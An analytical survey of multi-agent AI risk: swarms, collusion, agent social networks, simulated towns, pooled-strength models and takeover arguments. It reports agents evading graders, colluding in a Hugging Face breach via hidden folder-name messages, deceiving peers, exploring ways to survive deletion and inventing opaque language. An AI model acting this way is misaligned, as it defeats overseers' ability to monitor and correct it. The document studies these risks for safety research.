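Anderson expects a different failure from each kind of training. Fully cooperative training rewards the group's success and can teach agents to collude or to drop their own task for one the group assigns. One form is subagent training, which teaches agents to work under an orchestrator. OpenAI partly blames it for its agents' deference in the Hugging Face breach. Claude agents also coordinated without permission in AISI's tests, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training. He is less worried if subagent training causes most of this behaviour than if agents learn it as a generally useful strategy. Cooperative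 training can also make messages harder to monitor, because agents with a limited number of tokens learn to write tersely.

Relative-performance training rewards each agent for its share of the result. This encourages agents to leave work to others, to claim credit for that work, or to hide their own contributions so that nobody else can claim them. For example, research agents that can read each other's code might learn to write code that is hard to follow.

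Competitive training rewards an agent for its own gains, such as profit. It can lead to conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Claude's conduct in Vending-Bench Arena is an early sign of this. Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them hold on to their current goal more firmly, which could make them less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them or shut them down.

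Adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour may not help. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, training also favours agents that hide it from the grader, just as the monitor in the earlier example left mostly discreet agents.

This comparison is based on reasoning and a few incidents. To test it properly, researchers would need to train copies of one model under each scheme and then put them in the same situations.

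### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons he calls formation, drift and selection. He describes the evidence from the Hugging Face breach as mixed.

Formation depends on which agents look for partners. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal is more likely to fail alone and recruit others. OpenAI's agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, but many were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal was only to do well on a test. The breach therefore shows that stuck agents recruit, but not necessarily that ambitious agents do. Anderson expects these two groups to overlap more as agents become more capable, because agents will then get stuck only on the most ambitious goals. This is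 plausible for hard tasks, but no agent can solve a faulty test that has no solution, so swarms with modest goals could keep forming.

Drift is about which goals spread within a swarm. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to persuade others to adopt it. Anderson considers this step more speculative, and the breach counts against it, because the agents' methods became more drastic but their goal was still to do well on their test. The experiments on self-spreading ideas also count against it, because a love of whales spread on more models than the idea that AI should dominate people. An agent may try harder to spread an ambitious goal, but others may be less willing to adopt it.

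Selection is about which swarms survive. Anything that destroys swarms, whether a monitor or an accident, leaves behind the most persistent and covert ones. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually built another. This example shows that one swarm was persistent, but showing that removal makes swarms more persistent would require observing which of many swarms survived.

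Anderson then infers that persistent swarms will also be more ambitious, which is the weakest part of the argument. An agent can be stubborn about a trivial goal, such as getting a place in a gym class. An ambitious swarm also has to do more, which makes it easier to notice. If monitors catch ambitious swarms more often than modest ones, removal will favour the modest ones.

For selection to build up over time, later swarms must also inherit something from earlier ones. Anderson suggests this could happen through training. Accounts of the breach will almost certainly end up in future training data, and some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm during their training. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to form swarms with each generation of models.

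### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides the largest record of agents interacting over several months. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) collects almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that 184,909 agents wrote from the site's launch on 27 January 2026 to 6 October 2026.

In many ways, the agents' activity resembles that of people on similar sites. For example, a ten-hour-old post attracts comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. One difference is that a discussion twice as long has about twice as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about 1.7 times as many on Moltbook, where the agents post.

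The number of agents active on the site each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. We can learn little from this decline about which agents are fit to survive, because people decide whether to keep an agent running. About 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and many of these people may have lost interest.

People also write the agents' instructions, and the site cannot verify that an agent acts on its own. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to be directing each post, but that doesn't rule out simple scripts. Spam bots wrote about half of all the stored comments, on fewer than 1% of the posts, and the researchers had to exclude those posts from their analysis.

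Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs that the agents police each other. They found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt an agent to act. These posts were more likely than others to attract warnings, and insults were rare.

This is weak evidence that agents restrain each other. The method counts any post that contains a word such as "use", "run" or "should", so a recommendation to read a poem could be counted. The data include only 5,712 comments, so at least 85% of the posts had no recorded reply. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

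### AI Village

The AI Village is much smaller, but its agents work together on shared tasks. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and grew in little more than a year to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents use models from several developers, and each has its own computer. They share a group chat and usually pursue one goal, such as reducing global poverty or running merchandise shops, for one to three weeks.

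The Village shows how memory can cause drift. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to record in its memory file, and it summarises the file when the file gets too long. Conclusions survive this process better than caveats. If each summary had a 10% chance of dropping a caveat, the caveat would have about a 12% chance of surviving 20 summaries.

During the poverty project, the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool the agents had built for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded the rejection as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A claim can become exaggerated like this even if no agent intends to lie, because each agent builds on a record it trusts.

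The agents also removed the wrong members. In one game, a secret die roll decided which agents had to sabotage the group's code by hiding a reference to an egg in it. An agent running on DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. It also voted out Claude Code, which had had a technical failure. A human organiser confirmed the failure, but the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". If agents police each other this way, those that look innocent will persist, whether or not they are.

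The Village is not a controlled experiment. People set most of the goals and prod agents that stop working, and the group has grown over time. Many of the most striking statements are agents' descriptions of their own memory, and nobody can verify that these match what happens inside the model. An observer chose the incidents because they seemed worth telling, so they don't show how often such things happen.

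### Emergence World, first round

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and it needed credits to recharge. It could steal credits or earn them by impressing its neighbours, who voted on grants. The agents could also punch each other and burn down buildings, although the town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson.

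The crime counts below for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*, and the count for Grok comes from Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026).

| Model in the town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
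| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | about 180 |

Peaceful agents did not always outlive violent ones. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but all died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The hawk–dove game leaves out this kind of failure, since it assumes that every agent can keep itself alive between fights.

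The Claude agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed cases of deception. In 18 cases, most of them alike, an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none when it still had some. A monitor that counted only punches, thefts and fires would have recorded no incidents in the town.

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it.

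The evidence for this is thin. Claude's increase is three violations in 8,168 actions. Grok's drop is much larger, but it comes from only three agents. The two Grok rates also cover different periods, because the all-Grok town lasted only four days. Agents running the same model also differed greatly within the mixed town. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third, whose role was to mediate conflicts, committed three.

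The set-up also encouraged violence. The agents had a need for influence, and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, but also described physical violence as criminal. The results come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes. The researchers used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

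No town gained a new agent. The agents could vote to create one, and the mixed town approved a newcomer called Lux, but it never appeared. The experiment therefore shows which agents survived for 15 days but not which would multiply.

### Emergence World, second round

The second round began on 29 June 2026 and lasted 16 days. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban* (2026) describes eight towns with the same ten characters. Seven of the towns each used a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of them.

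This time the researchers staged three attacks. On day 4, they sent messages promising free credits to agents that ran a piece of code. On day 10, they issued a false notice that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On day 13, they introduced a tool that let agents read each other's private diaries, and stated openly that the access came from a hack.

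According to Qubit, agents recognised the day 4 messages as a scam and fell for it anyway. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to kill another agent. As in the AI Village, the group could remove a member on bad evidence. When agents believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

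The Grok town again died out on the fourth day, although it ran on a newer model. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. Two early collapses suggest a lasting weakness in this family of models, but an attack that day makes the second collapse harder to interpret.

The most widely reported finding was that agents developed language that people could not follow. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the share of messages that the researchers failed to understand approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and exceeded 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% for DeepSeek and mostly stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. Agents used one invented phrase, "ledger remembers who", almost 5,000 times to warn that no action would go unpunished.

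Satya Nitta, head of Emergence AI, the company behind the experiment, told reporters there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. But he also said nobody knew why they communicated this way, which makes it hard to be sure of their intentions. People who work together also develop jargon without meaning to hide anything.

Actualno reports that the three models Nitta's team considers most advanced were also the hardest to understand. If capability were unrelated to how hard a model is to understand, the three hardest to understand of the six surviving single-model towns would match the team's top three by chance one time in 20. The match would be suggestive if the team had ranked the models before it saw the results.

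Emergence AI also stands to benefit from alarming results. It develops AI agents, and Antena 3 quotes its call for "formally verified" safety architectures, which use mathematical proofs to limit what agents can do. The press accounts of the second round rely on the company's own statements.

If the language changed as reported, it did so within days and without new training, so the change must have been in the agents' memories and shared records. An owner could probably undo it by restoring earlier copies, but would first have to notice a problem, which is harder when half of the messages are unreadable.

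## Whether many small powers add up to a large one or check one another

People disagree about what would happen in a world with many capable agents whose goals are incompatible. Some expect the agents to expose and obstruct each other, which would keep humans in control. Others expect the agents to combine their abilities and overcome the limits each one faces alone. The disagreement is partly about how well agents can work together, which experiments can measure, and partly about whether rival agents would want to cooperate.

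### A model of pooled strength

Suppose one agent has strength 1 and k agents working together have strength k^b. The exponent b describes how well they combine. If b is 1, their strengths add up. If b is between 0 and 1, each new agent adds less than the one before, perhaps because the agents duplicate work or wait for each other. If b is above 1, the group is stronger than the sum of its members. If b is 0, extra agents add nothing, and if b is below 0, they get in each other's way so much that a group achieves less than one agent would.

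Suppose a state is 1,000 times as strong as one agent. The group matches the state when k^b = 1,000, which requires k = 1,000^(1/b) members.

| b | Doubling the group multiplies its strength by | Agents needed to match the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | about 320 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | about 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1,000,000 |

All of these numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much stronger a state is than an agent, and strength isn't one quantity, since a state is good at arresting people but often bad at patching servers. The table is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on b. Two people who agree about what one agent can do could still disagree a thousandfold about how many agents would be dangerous, because they assume different values of b.

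The table also leaves out agents that side with the state. Suppose b is 0.7 and 19,000 agents work for the state, which doubles its strength to 2,000. The attackers then need about 52,000 agents. So agents can check one another without fighting over a server, if enough of them work for the defence.

A group's b depends on the task. Ten thousand agents scanning for weak passwords can check about ten thousand times as many servers as one agent. But when they judge whether a plan will work, shared mistakes cap what they gain from numbers, so b falls towards 0 as the group grows. A powerful swarm can therefore still have poor judgment, like the Hugging Face attackers, who held a false belief about the scorer.

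### Searching for flaws with 45 agents

One experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 compared agents that cooperate with agents that work alone. The researchers asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. These agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

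With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. Using tokens as a proxy for the number of agents would give a b of about 1.8, which is much too high because roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories where the researchers had told the independent agents to look.

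Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw, which would put b near 1. By the rounded figures, the swarm did slightly better, finding about five flaws per million tokens against three, although 21 flaws are too few to give a precise rate. The swarm's real advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look. Its members built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Even so, they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws in all, so the choice of model may matter more than whether the agents work together or alone.

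Since Anthropic ran only one size of swarm, the experiment can't show how output changes as a group grows. The agents also faced no opponent. Anderson thinks real attackers gain more from working together, partly because they can do more before the defenders respond. If the defenders take an hour to react, a hundred agents can do a hundred hours of work in that time. One agent can also ask another to check its section for a particular weakness, which helps the group link several flaws into one attack. Current models rarely make such connections unprompted, even when they have all the necessary information. But a hundred agents are easier to detect than one, so the defenders may respond sooner.

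### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Work on software flaws is easy to divide among agents, but work on a large program is harder to divide because the pieces have to fit together. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours, it measured what share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) reached the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent worked on was written by others.

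| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and a steeply falling share as groups grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, as each agent kept to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

At 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, and both groups left most of theirs unfinished. b is low when larger groups propose more changes but merge a smaller share of them. For example, if each agent proposes the same number of changes, and 10 agents merge 80% of theirs while 80 agents merge 10%, both groups merge the same number and b is 0.

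Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. This can keep b close to 1 if the job splits into separate pieces, as an attack on 80 unconnected town councils would. Disabling a national payment system and stopping its staff from restoring it probably would not split this way, because the agents would have to time their actions and adjust to what the others had done. Only Sonnet 5 showed some of the ability to coordinate like this. Merged changes are also a generous measure of success, because all the games were bad.

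The members of these groups shared a goal, and rivals combine less well. While the three Claude agents fought over which language to use for the backend, their b was below 0. The most dangerous coalition would therefore probably consist of agents with compatible goals rather than a cross-section of all the agents in the world. The number of such agents is a separate matter from the total number of agents.

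### Why rivals might keep each other in check

The most dramatic argument that agents would check one another is the "battle royale" argument. If every agent wants all of the world's resources for its own purpose, each threatens all the others. An agent that waits before attacking humanity gets stronger, but it also faces more rivals. If it has a chance P of defeating humanity and would then have to beat N − 1 equally matched rivals, its overall chance of winning is P/N.

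If P grows by 50% a year while N doubles, that chance shrinks by a quarter every year, so the agent does best to attack at once, even if P is only 1%. People would then see a long series of hopeless attacks, which would give them plenty of warning. If P doubles while N grows by 50%, the agent should wait, and people may never get those warnings.

On this view, alliances between agents don't last, because each member expects the others to turn on it and would rather strike first. Agents also have an incentive to betray each other to humans, since this removes a competitor and earns the humans' trust. If one agent came close to winning, the rest would unite against it, siding with humans if necessary.

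One reply is that rivals could avoid war by dividing the prize in proportion to their strength, if they could trust each other to keep the deal. Another is that hardly any real agent has unlimited goals. The agents in the incidents of 2026 wanted a flag, a statistic or a good score. An agent with such a limited goal has little reason to fight everyone else, but also little reason to watch its neighbours and report them. Without the assumption of unlimited goals, agents look less dangerous both to us and to each other.

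Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own ends. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services as a whole. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a later look back at the report, describes agents with narrow tasks as just one kind of component. Drexler has also argued that collusion among even very capable systems is fragile under conditions that developers can easily arrange, such as giving the systems different training and competing roles.

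The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be something like services, but they colluded anyway. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument, because almost all of the agents shared a model, a kind of task and a place to leave messages, which are nearly the worst possible conditions for it. But a leading developer did fail to arrange the conditions that Drexler considers natural. Critics of the services model raise a deeper objection that a service capable enough to do the hardest work may itself be an agent that is difficult to control.

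Drexler also relies on deterrence. According to *Drexler on AI Risk*, a forum post about one of his talks, he expects powerful actors not to attempt a takeover because they would run a serious risk of being stopped and ending up worse off. Deterrence should work on a company or a government, but it works less well on an agent that has a backup or expects its developer to delete it soon.

### Would anyone tell?

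Rivals can check a conspiracy only if someone exposes it. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Then a conspiracy of 100 agents would stay secret 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 almost never would. If that were true, it would be very reassuring, because even a perfectly efficient coalition needs 1,000 members to match the state in the table above.

But the members' chances of talking may not be independent. If the members are copies and either all or none of them would talk, a conspiracy of any size has a 99% chance of staying secret. The Hugging Face attack is closer to this case. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, all of them would have stayed silent only about once in 170,000 times. So either the chance was far lower,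 or the agents' decisions were closely linked.

The agents' silence is weaker evidence about how coalitions of rivals would behave. Most of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat and had nothing to gain by telling anyone, whereas an agent that could ruin a competitor with one message might be quite likely to send it. One such member is enough to make a conspiracy fail. This is a good reason to use many different models, though the variety helps only if someone receives the message and believes it.

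### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, or about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

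The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more cheaply, which would increase their number again. To avoid shutdown, they would need servers that people could not or would not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, much as people who want a revolution avoid uprisings that would fail. Wiblin and Harris (2023) later interviewed him about the same claim in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

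Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI systems would not help if the systems have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The relevant comparison would then be between the total strength of the AI systems and that of humans.

This reply depends on his stated premise that people "for some weird reason" keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. That is a large assumption, because the coalition would have to include the systems that people were using for defence. Critics add that many of his steps seem to need something like a general staff, which keeps an accurate picture of the world and gives orders that the rest follow.

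The pooling model shows how much work the premise does. With 300 million agents on the same side, joint strength exceeds 1,000 as long as b is above about 0.35, so even very clumsy cooperation would be enough. If the agents split into 1,000 equal factions that refuse to cooperate, each faction has 300,000 members and needs a b of about 0.55. Karnofsky is therefore right that sheer numbers can make up for poor coordination. They can't make up for agents being on opposite sides. (It would be rash to trust the formula at such sizes, as no experiment with cooperating agents has come anywhere near them.)

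The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. Roughly 700 agents divided up an attack without a central command, so the critics may overestimate how much organisation a swarm needs. But the agents were wrong about the point that mattered most to them. A swarm trying to defeat a state would have to be right about many such points while its opponents tried to mislead it.

Agents might also end up on the same side without any agreement between them. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It considers company heads, heads of state and military officials most likely to stage a coup this way. Agents with a shared loyalty would not have to bargain, divide the gains or guard against each other. The analysis concerns systems that surpass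 the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, so a coup by today's agents is less likely. A coup would also make the comparison with a state misleading, because part of the state would be on the agents' side.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of limited agents, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a customer asks for a financial report. One agent splits up the job, another finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations. The first then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

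They expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialist models and a system to route work between them. Agents also exchange information faster than people do, and a coordinator can deal directly with every member, so a network needs fewer layers of management than a human organisation.

Different skills can raise b above 1, but only up to a certain group size. Suppose a job needs four skills and each agent has one of them at random. A group of four has all four skills 9% of the time, a group of eight 62% and a group of sixteen 96%. The first doubling multiplies the chance of success by more than six, and the second by only about 1.5. A group of identical agents that all lack the same skill can't do the job, however large the group is. So the groups that agree most easily may gain the least from each other's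 skills.

How fast a patchwork AGI might form depends on how much work it takes to connect agents. If every connection has to be custom-built, the network stays sparse. Common communication standards could remove almost all of that work, and the network might then grow faster than the safeguards. A patchwork AGI could also form suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for distributing tasks. Some of its parts might be people, doing physical or highly specialised jobs for a network that set the objectives itself.

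People might not notice a group's combined power at first, because a test of a single model would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring what groups can do. Warning signs would include groups that routinely solve a wide range of problems no member could solve alone, and stable clusters of agents with unusually heavy traffic between them.

A network that can do anything for a paying customer may still have no goals of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think a group may acquire aims that differ from its members' aims, as a corporation can, but a market full of rivals might not. The network would then be dangerous mainly as a tool. One agent with a bad goal and enough money could hire specialists for the skills it lacked, and they might never learn what they were helping with. In terms of the model, the agent would get the strength of a coalition without finding partners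 who shared its goal.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a patchwork of many agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. A regulator can't easily inspect the reasoning inside one large model, but it can see messages and payments between agents, slow them down or require permission for them. This holds only while the agents use channels that the regulator can see, and the OpenAI agents passed messages through folder names.

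### Whether one attack sets off others

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) conjectures, without proving it, that several AGIs will stay at peace only if each would lose by seizing power. If even one stood to gain, or had nothing to lose, its attack could draw people and other systems into the conflict. If this were also true of limited agents, it would be alarming, because nobody could ensure that all of ten thousand agents preferred peace.

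His model of a single system suggests how a chain reaction could work. An agent earns 1 in every round it runs and values each round at 99% of the one before. In each round, there is a 1% chance that people shut it down for good. If the agent seizes control, it loses 1 immediately but can no longer be shut down. It attacks because seizing control is worth 98 overall, while waiting peacefully is worth about 50.

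Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds. If a failed attack means shutdown, an agent should attack only if its chance of success is above about 52%, and an agent that can't defeat a state on its own has a lower chance than that when it acts alone.

But if another agent attacks first, frightened officials may start switching off agents of every kind. If the chance of shutdown rises to 10% a round, waiting is worth only about 9, and an attack becomes worthwhile at a 10% chance of success. If the chance of shutdown rises to 50%, a 3% chance of success is enough. Previously peaceful agents then have little to lose by attacking. The first attack may also keep the defenders busy, which improves the odds for any other agent that attacks.

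A state could reduce this danger by shutting down only the agents involved and making clear to the others that they will be spared. That is harder when a thousand bystanders run on the same model as the attacker, since whatever made it attack may soon affect them too. Sparing them keeps them from becoming desperate but leaves them free to attack.

So far there is little sign of such chains. The agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal is not known to have provoked any other agent. News of the break-in at Hugging Face did draw in hundreds of agents, but they joined because they saw an opportunity, not because they feared being shut down. Saklakov also mentions that people might try to play AI systems against each other, which he considers hard to formalise. Doing so would carry the same risk, because a system encouraged to attack a rival might not stop at that rival.

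### Harm that needs no takeover

Even if rival agents always stop each other from defeating a state, as the optimists expect, one of them could still ruin a dental practice, because the optimists' argument doesn't require the others to protect it. The battle royale argument even predicts frequent attacks by weak agents, which could do this kind of damage without conquering the world.

Fights between agents can also hurt bystanders. Suppose two agents fight for control of a server that also runs a clinic's appointment system. Each agent loses 0.1 by fighting, while the clinic loses 5. Agents that care only about their own goals ignore the clinic's loss, so the range of deals they both prefer to fighting is just 0.2 wide, and a small misjudgement can start a fight. If the law made each agent's owner pay half of the clinic's loss, and the agents took this into account, the range would be 5.2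 wide. Liability would then give the agents a strong reason to settle, as well as compensating the clinic if they fought.

Anthropic's experiments involved no real bystanders. Real ones would have included anyone who needed the shared backend while the agents fought over it, and anyone with an ordinary job to submit to the flooded queue. Self-replicating malware like the agents' could also spread to machines that neither side cared about.

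Separate attacks on weak targets also add up without any coordination. A thousand agents that each break into a different town council do a thousand times the damage of one. Such attacks could bring down many of a state's agencies at once, even if no agent or coalition is strong enough to defeat the state.

The failures are more likely to come at once if the attackers are closely linked. Suppose a state has 500 agencies, each with a 1% chance of being out of action on any given day. If the failures are independent, about five agencies are down on a typical day, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. If one cause triggers all the attackers together, the average is still five a day, but all 500 agencies fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

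Anderson describes how such a common cause could arise. Many agents may use the same website or work in the same company's codebase, and something there could lead them all to misbehave at about the same time. They would not need a plan or a lasting hidden goal, so tests for these would miss the danger. He recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, which are less likely to be affected by the same thing. Rival agents can likewise check each other only if they are unlikely to fail together.

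### How long the intermediate period might last

According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, people might deliberately bring about a multipolar outcome because they thought it safer. But Bostrom did not assume it would last. He thought a second technological leap could later give one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage, according to the blog summary *Superintelligence* (2020). The powers might also unite by treaty, which could spare them wars and arms races.

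The present scenario is set before any of this, and its limit on what an agent can do applies only to that period. If a state is 1,000 times as strong as an agent, the agent catches up after its strength has doubled ten times relative to the state's. With b = 0.7, a thousand agents together are about 126 times as strong as one, so a coalition of that size needs only three doublings. If a doubling took six months, the coalition would match the state in a year and a half and the single agent in five years. These figures are also assumptions, and a state that uses good agents of its own might not fall behind at all.

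The existence of many competitors today does not show that they will still be there in twenty years. People who expect a lasting balance often point to ecosystems and markets where many competitors have coexisted for a long time, but we mostly see the systems that survived. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds within a few decades of its arrival, and most start-ups fail.

The period may also end irreversibly. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one system might come to control everything, describes that outcome as overwhelmingly likely to be stable once it occurs. If it had a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance of avoiding it for twenty years would be about 36%.

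*The polarity problem* uses a thought experiment to show why the number of surviving powers matters. Suppose one in ten AGIs shares human values. If a single AGI ends up in charge, there is a 10% chance that it shares them. If twenty survive, there is an 88% chance that at least one does, assuming their values are independent. If the twenty are copies of one model with the same values, the chance is still 10%. Even if one of the twenty is friendly, it might be able to protect people, or the other nineteen might combine against it.

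A short intermediate period would leave little time to prepare. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that some of the hardest problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence exists to help with them, and faster than human institutions can normally react. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. States will have more bargaining power in negotiating such agreements while no agent can defeat them.

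## What should be studied, and how

If the period when there are many limited agents is short, there won't be time to study everything, so the order of research matters. The six questions below build on each other. For example, an agent that mistakes a rival for a software fault will not try to bargain with it. A researcher who saw that agents rarely reached agreements might conclude that the agents bargain badly, when they didn't know there was anyone to bargain with.

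| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| 1. When does an agent recognise a rival as a party with its own goal? | Time from the first interference until the agent correctly states the rival's goal, and how often it sees a rival where there is none |
| 2. What makes agents escalate, stop or call a human? | The most harmful step each agent takes, and whether it contacts a human before that step |
| 3. Which agreements hold? | The share of agreements still intact after a day, a week and a month, when breaking them would pay |
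| 4. When does cooperation turn against outsiders? | What outsiders lose, compared with the same situation when the agents cannot cooperate |
| 5. How do outcomes change with numbers and diversity? | Output and damage at four or more group sizes, with one model and with several |
| 6. Which traits spread? | The share of agents with each trait, before and after people choose which agents to keep and copy |

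The first measurement needs a control, so a rival agent should undo the test agent's work in half of the episodes and a faulty script should undo it in the other half. An agent that always suspects a rival would then be wrong in the faulty-script episodes. Researchers should also score whether the agent identifies the rival's motive correctly, since the Claude agents that fought over the backend mistook each other for saboteurs.

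Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but do not tend to act on this without prompting. Adding a one-line reminder of these incentives to half of the episodes would test this conclusion. If the reminder prevents fights, the agents already had the ability but did not use it unprompted.

The second question involves a trade-off, because people want agents that can work unsupervised, without asking about every small obstacle. Suppose an avoidable fight is 20 times as bad as interrupting a human, and a human can always prevent the fight. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a fight is above 5%. Researchers can vary that chance and see how high it must be before agents ask.

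To find out which agreements hold, researchers have to make it tempting to break them. Once two agents have agreed to share a server, researchers could give one of them a private chance to take it over, with the timing and the size of the reward chosen at random. They could also upgrade one agent to a stronger model halfway through, which would test Fearon's claim that an expected shift in power can prevent a deal both sides want.

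The agents' own profits are a poor measure for the fourth question, because useful cooperation and collusion both raise them. Suppose customers buy 120 units a round and pay 15 each when the sellers can exchange messages, but 11 when they can't. The messages then cost customers 480 a round.

Answering the fifth question requires testing groups of several sizes, because the benefit of extra agents may shrink as a group grows. If doubling a group raises its output by 60%, the exponent b in the model of pooled strength is about 0.7 at that size, but it could be lower at the next doubling.

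Answering the last question requires an experiment in which agents can multiply, which they never did in Emergence World. Suppose 30% of the agents in a market are aggressive. Over a month, customers drop some agents and copy others, so that the number of aggressive agents grows by 20% and the number of other agents falls by 10%. The aggressive share rises to about 36%. Researchers could run the market again and let customers read complaints about each agent, to see whether the rise depended on what customers knew.

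### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which outcomes are possible or stable under stated assumptions | Whether real agents meet the assumptions |
| Matrix games | How a model's choices respond to payoffs | What it does when nobody lists its options |
| Shared software environments | What causes agents with real tools to fight or make peace | How often such conflicts arise elsewhere |
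| Simulated economies | How prices, trust and alliances develop over many rounds | Whether a result depends on how the researchers wrote the customers |
| Observation of live deployments | What agents do when the owners and the stakes are real | Why they do it |
| Incident analysis | That a failure can happen, and through which steps | How often it happens |

Researchers can easily repeat matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, thousands of times, but they decide in advance what the agents can do. The Mythos 5 agents came up with the idea of a tournament to decide which language to use, without being offered that option. A game with only two allowed moves could not have revealed that they would do this.

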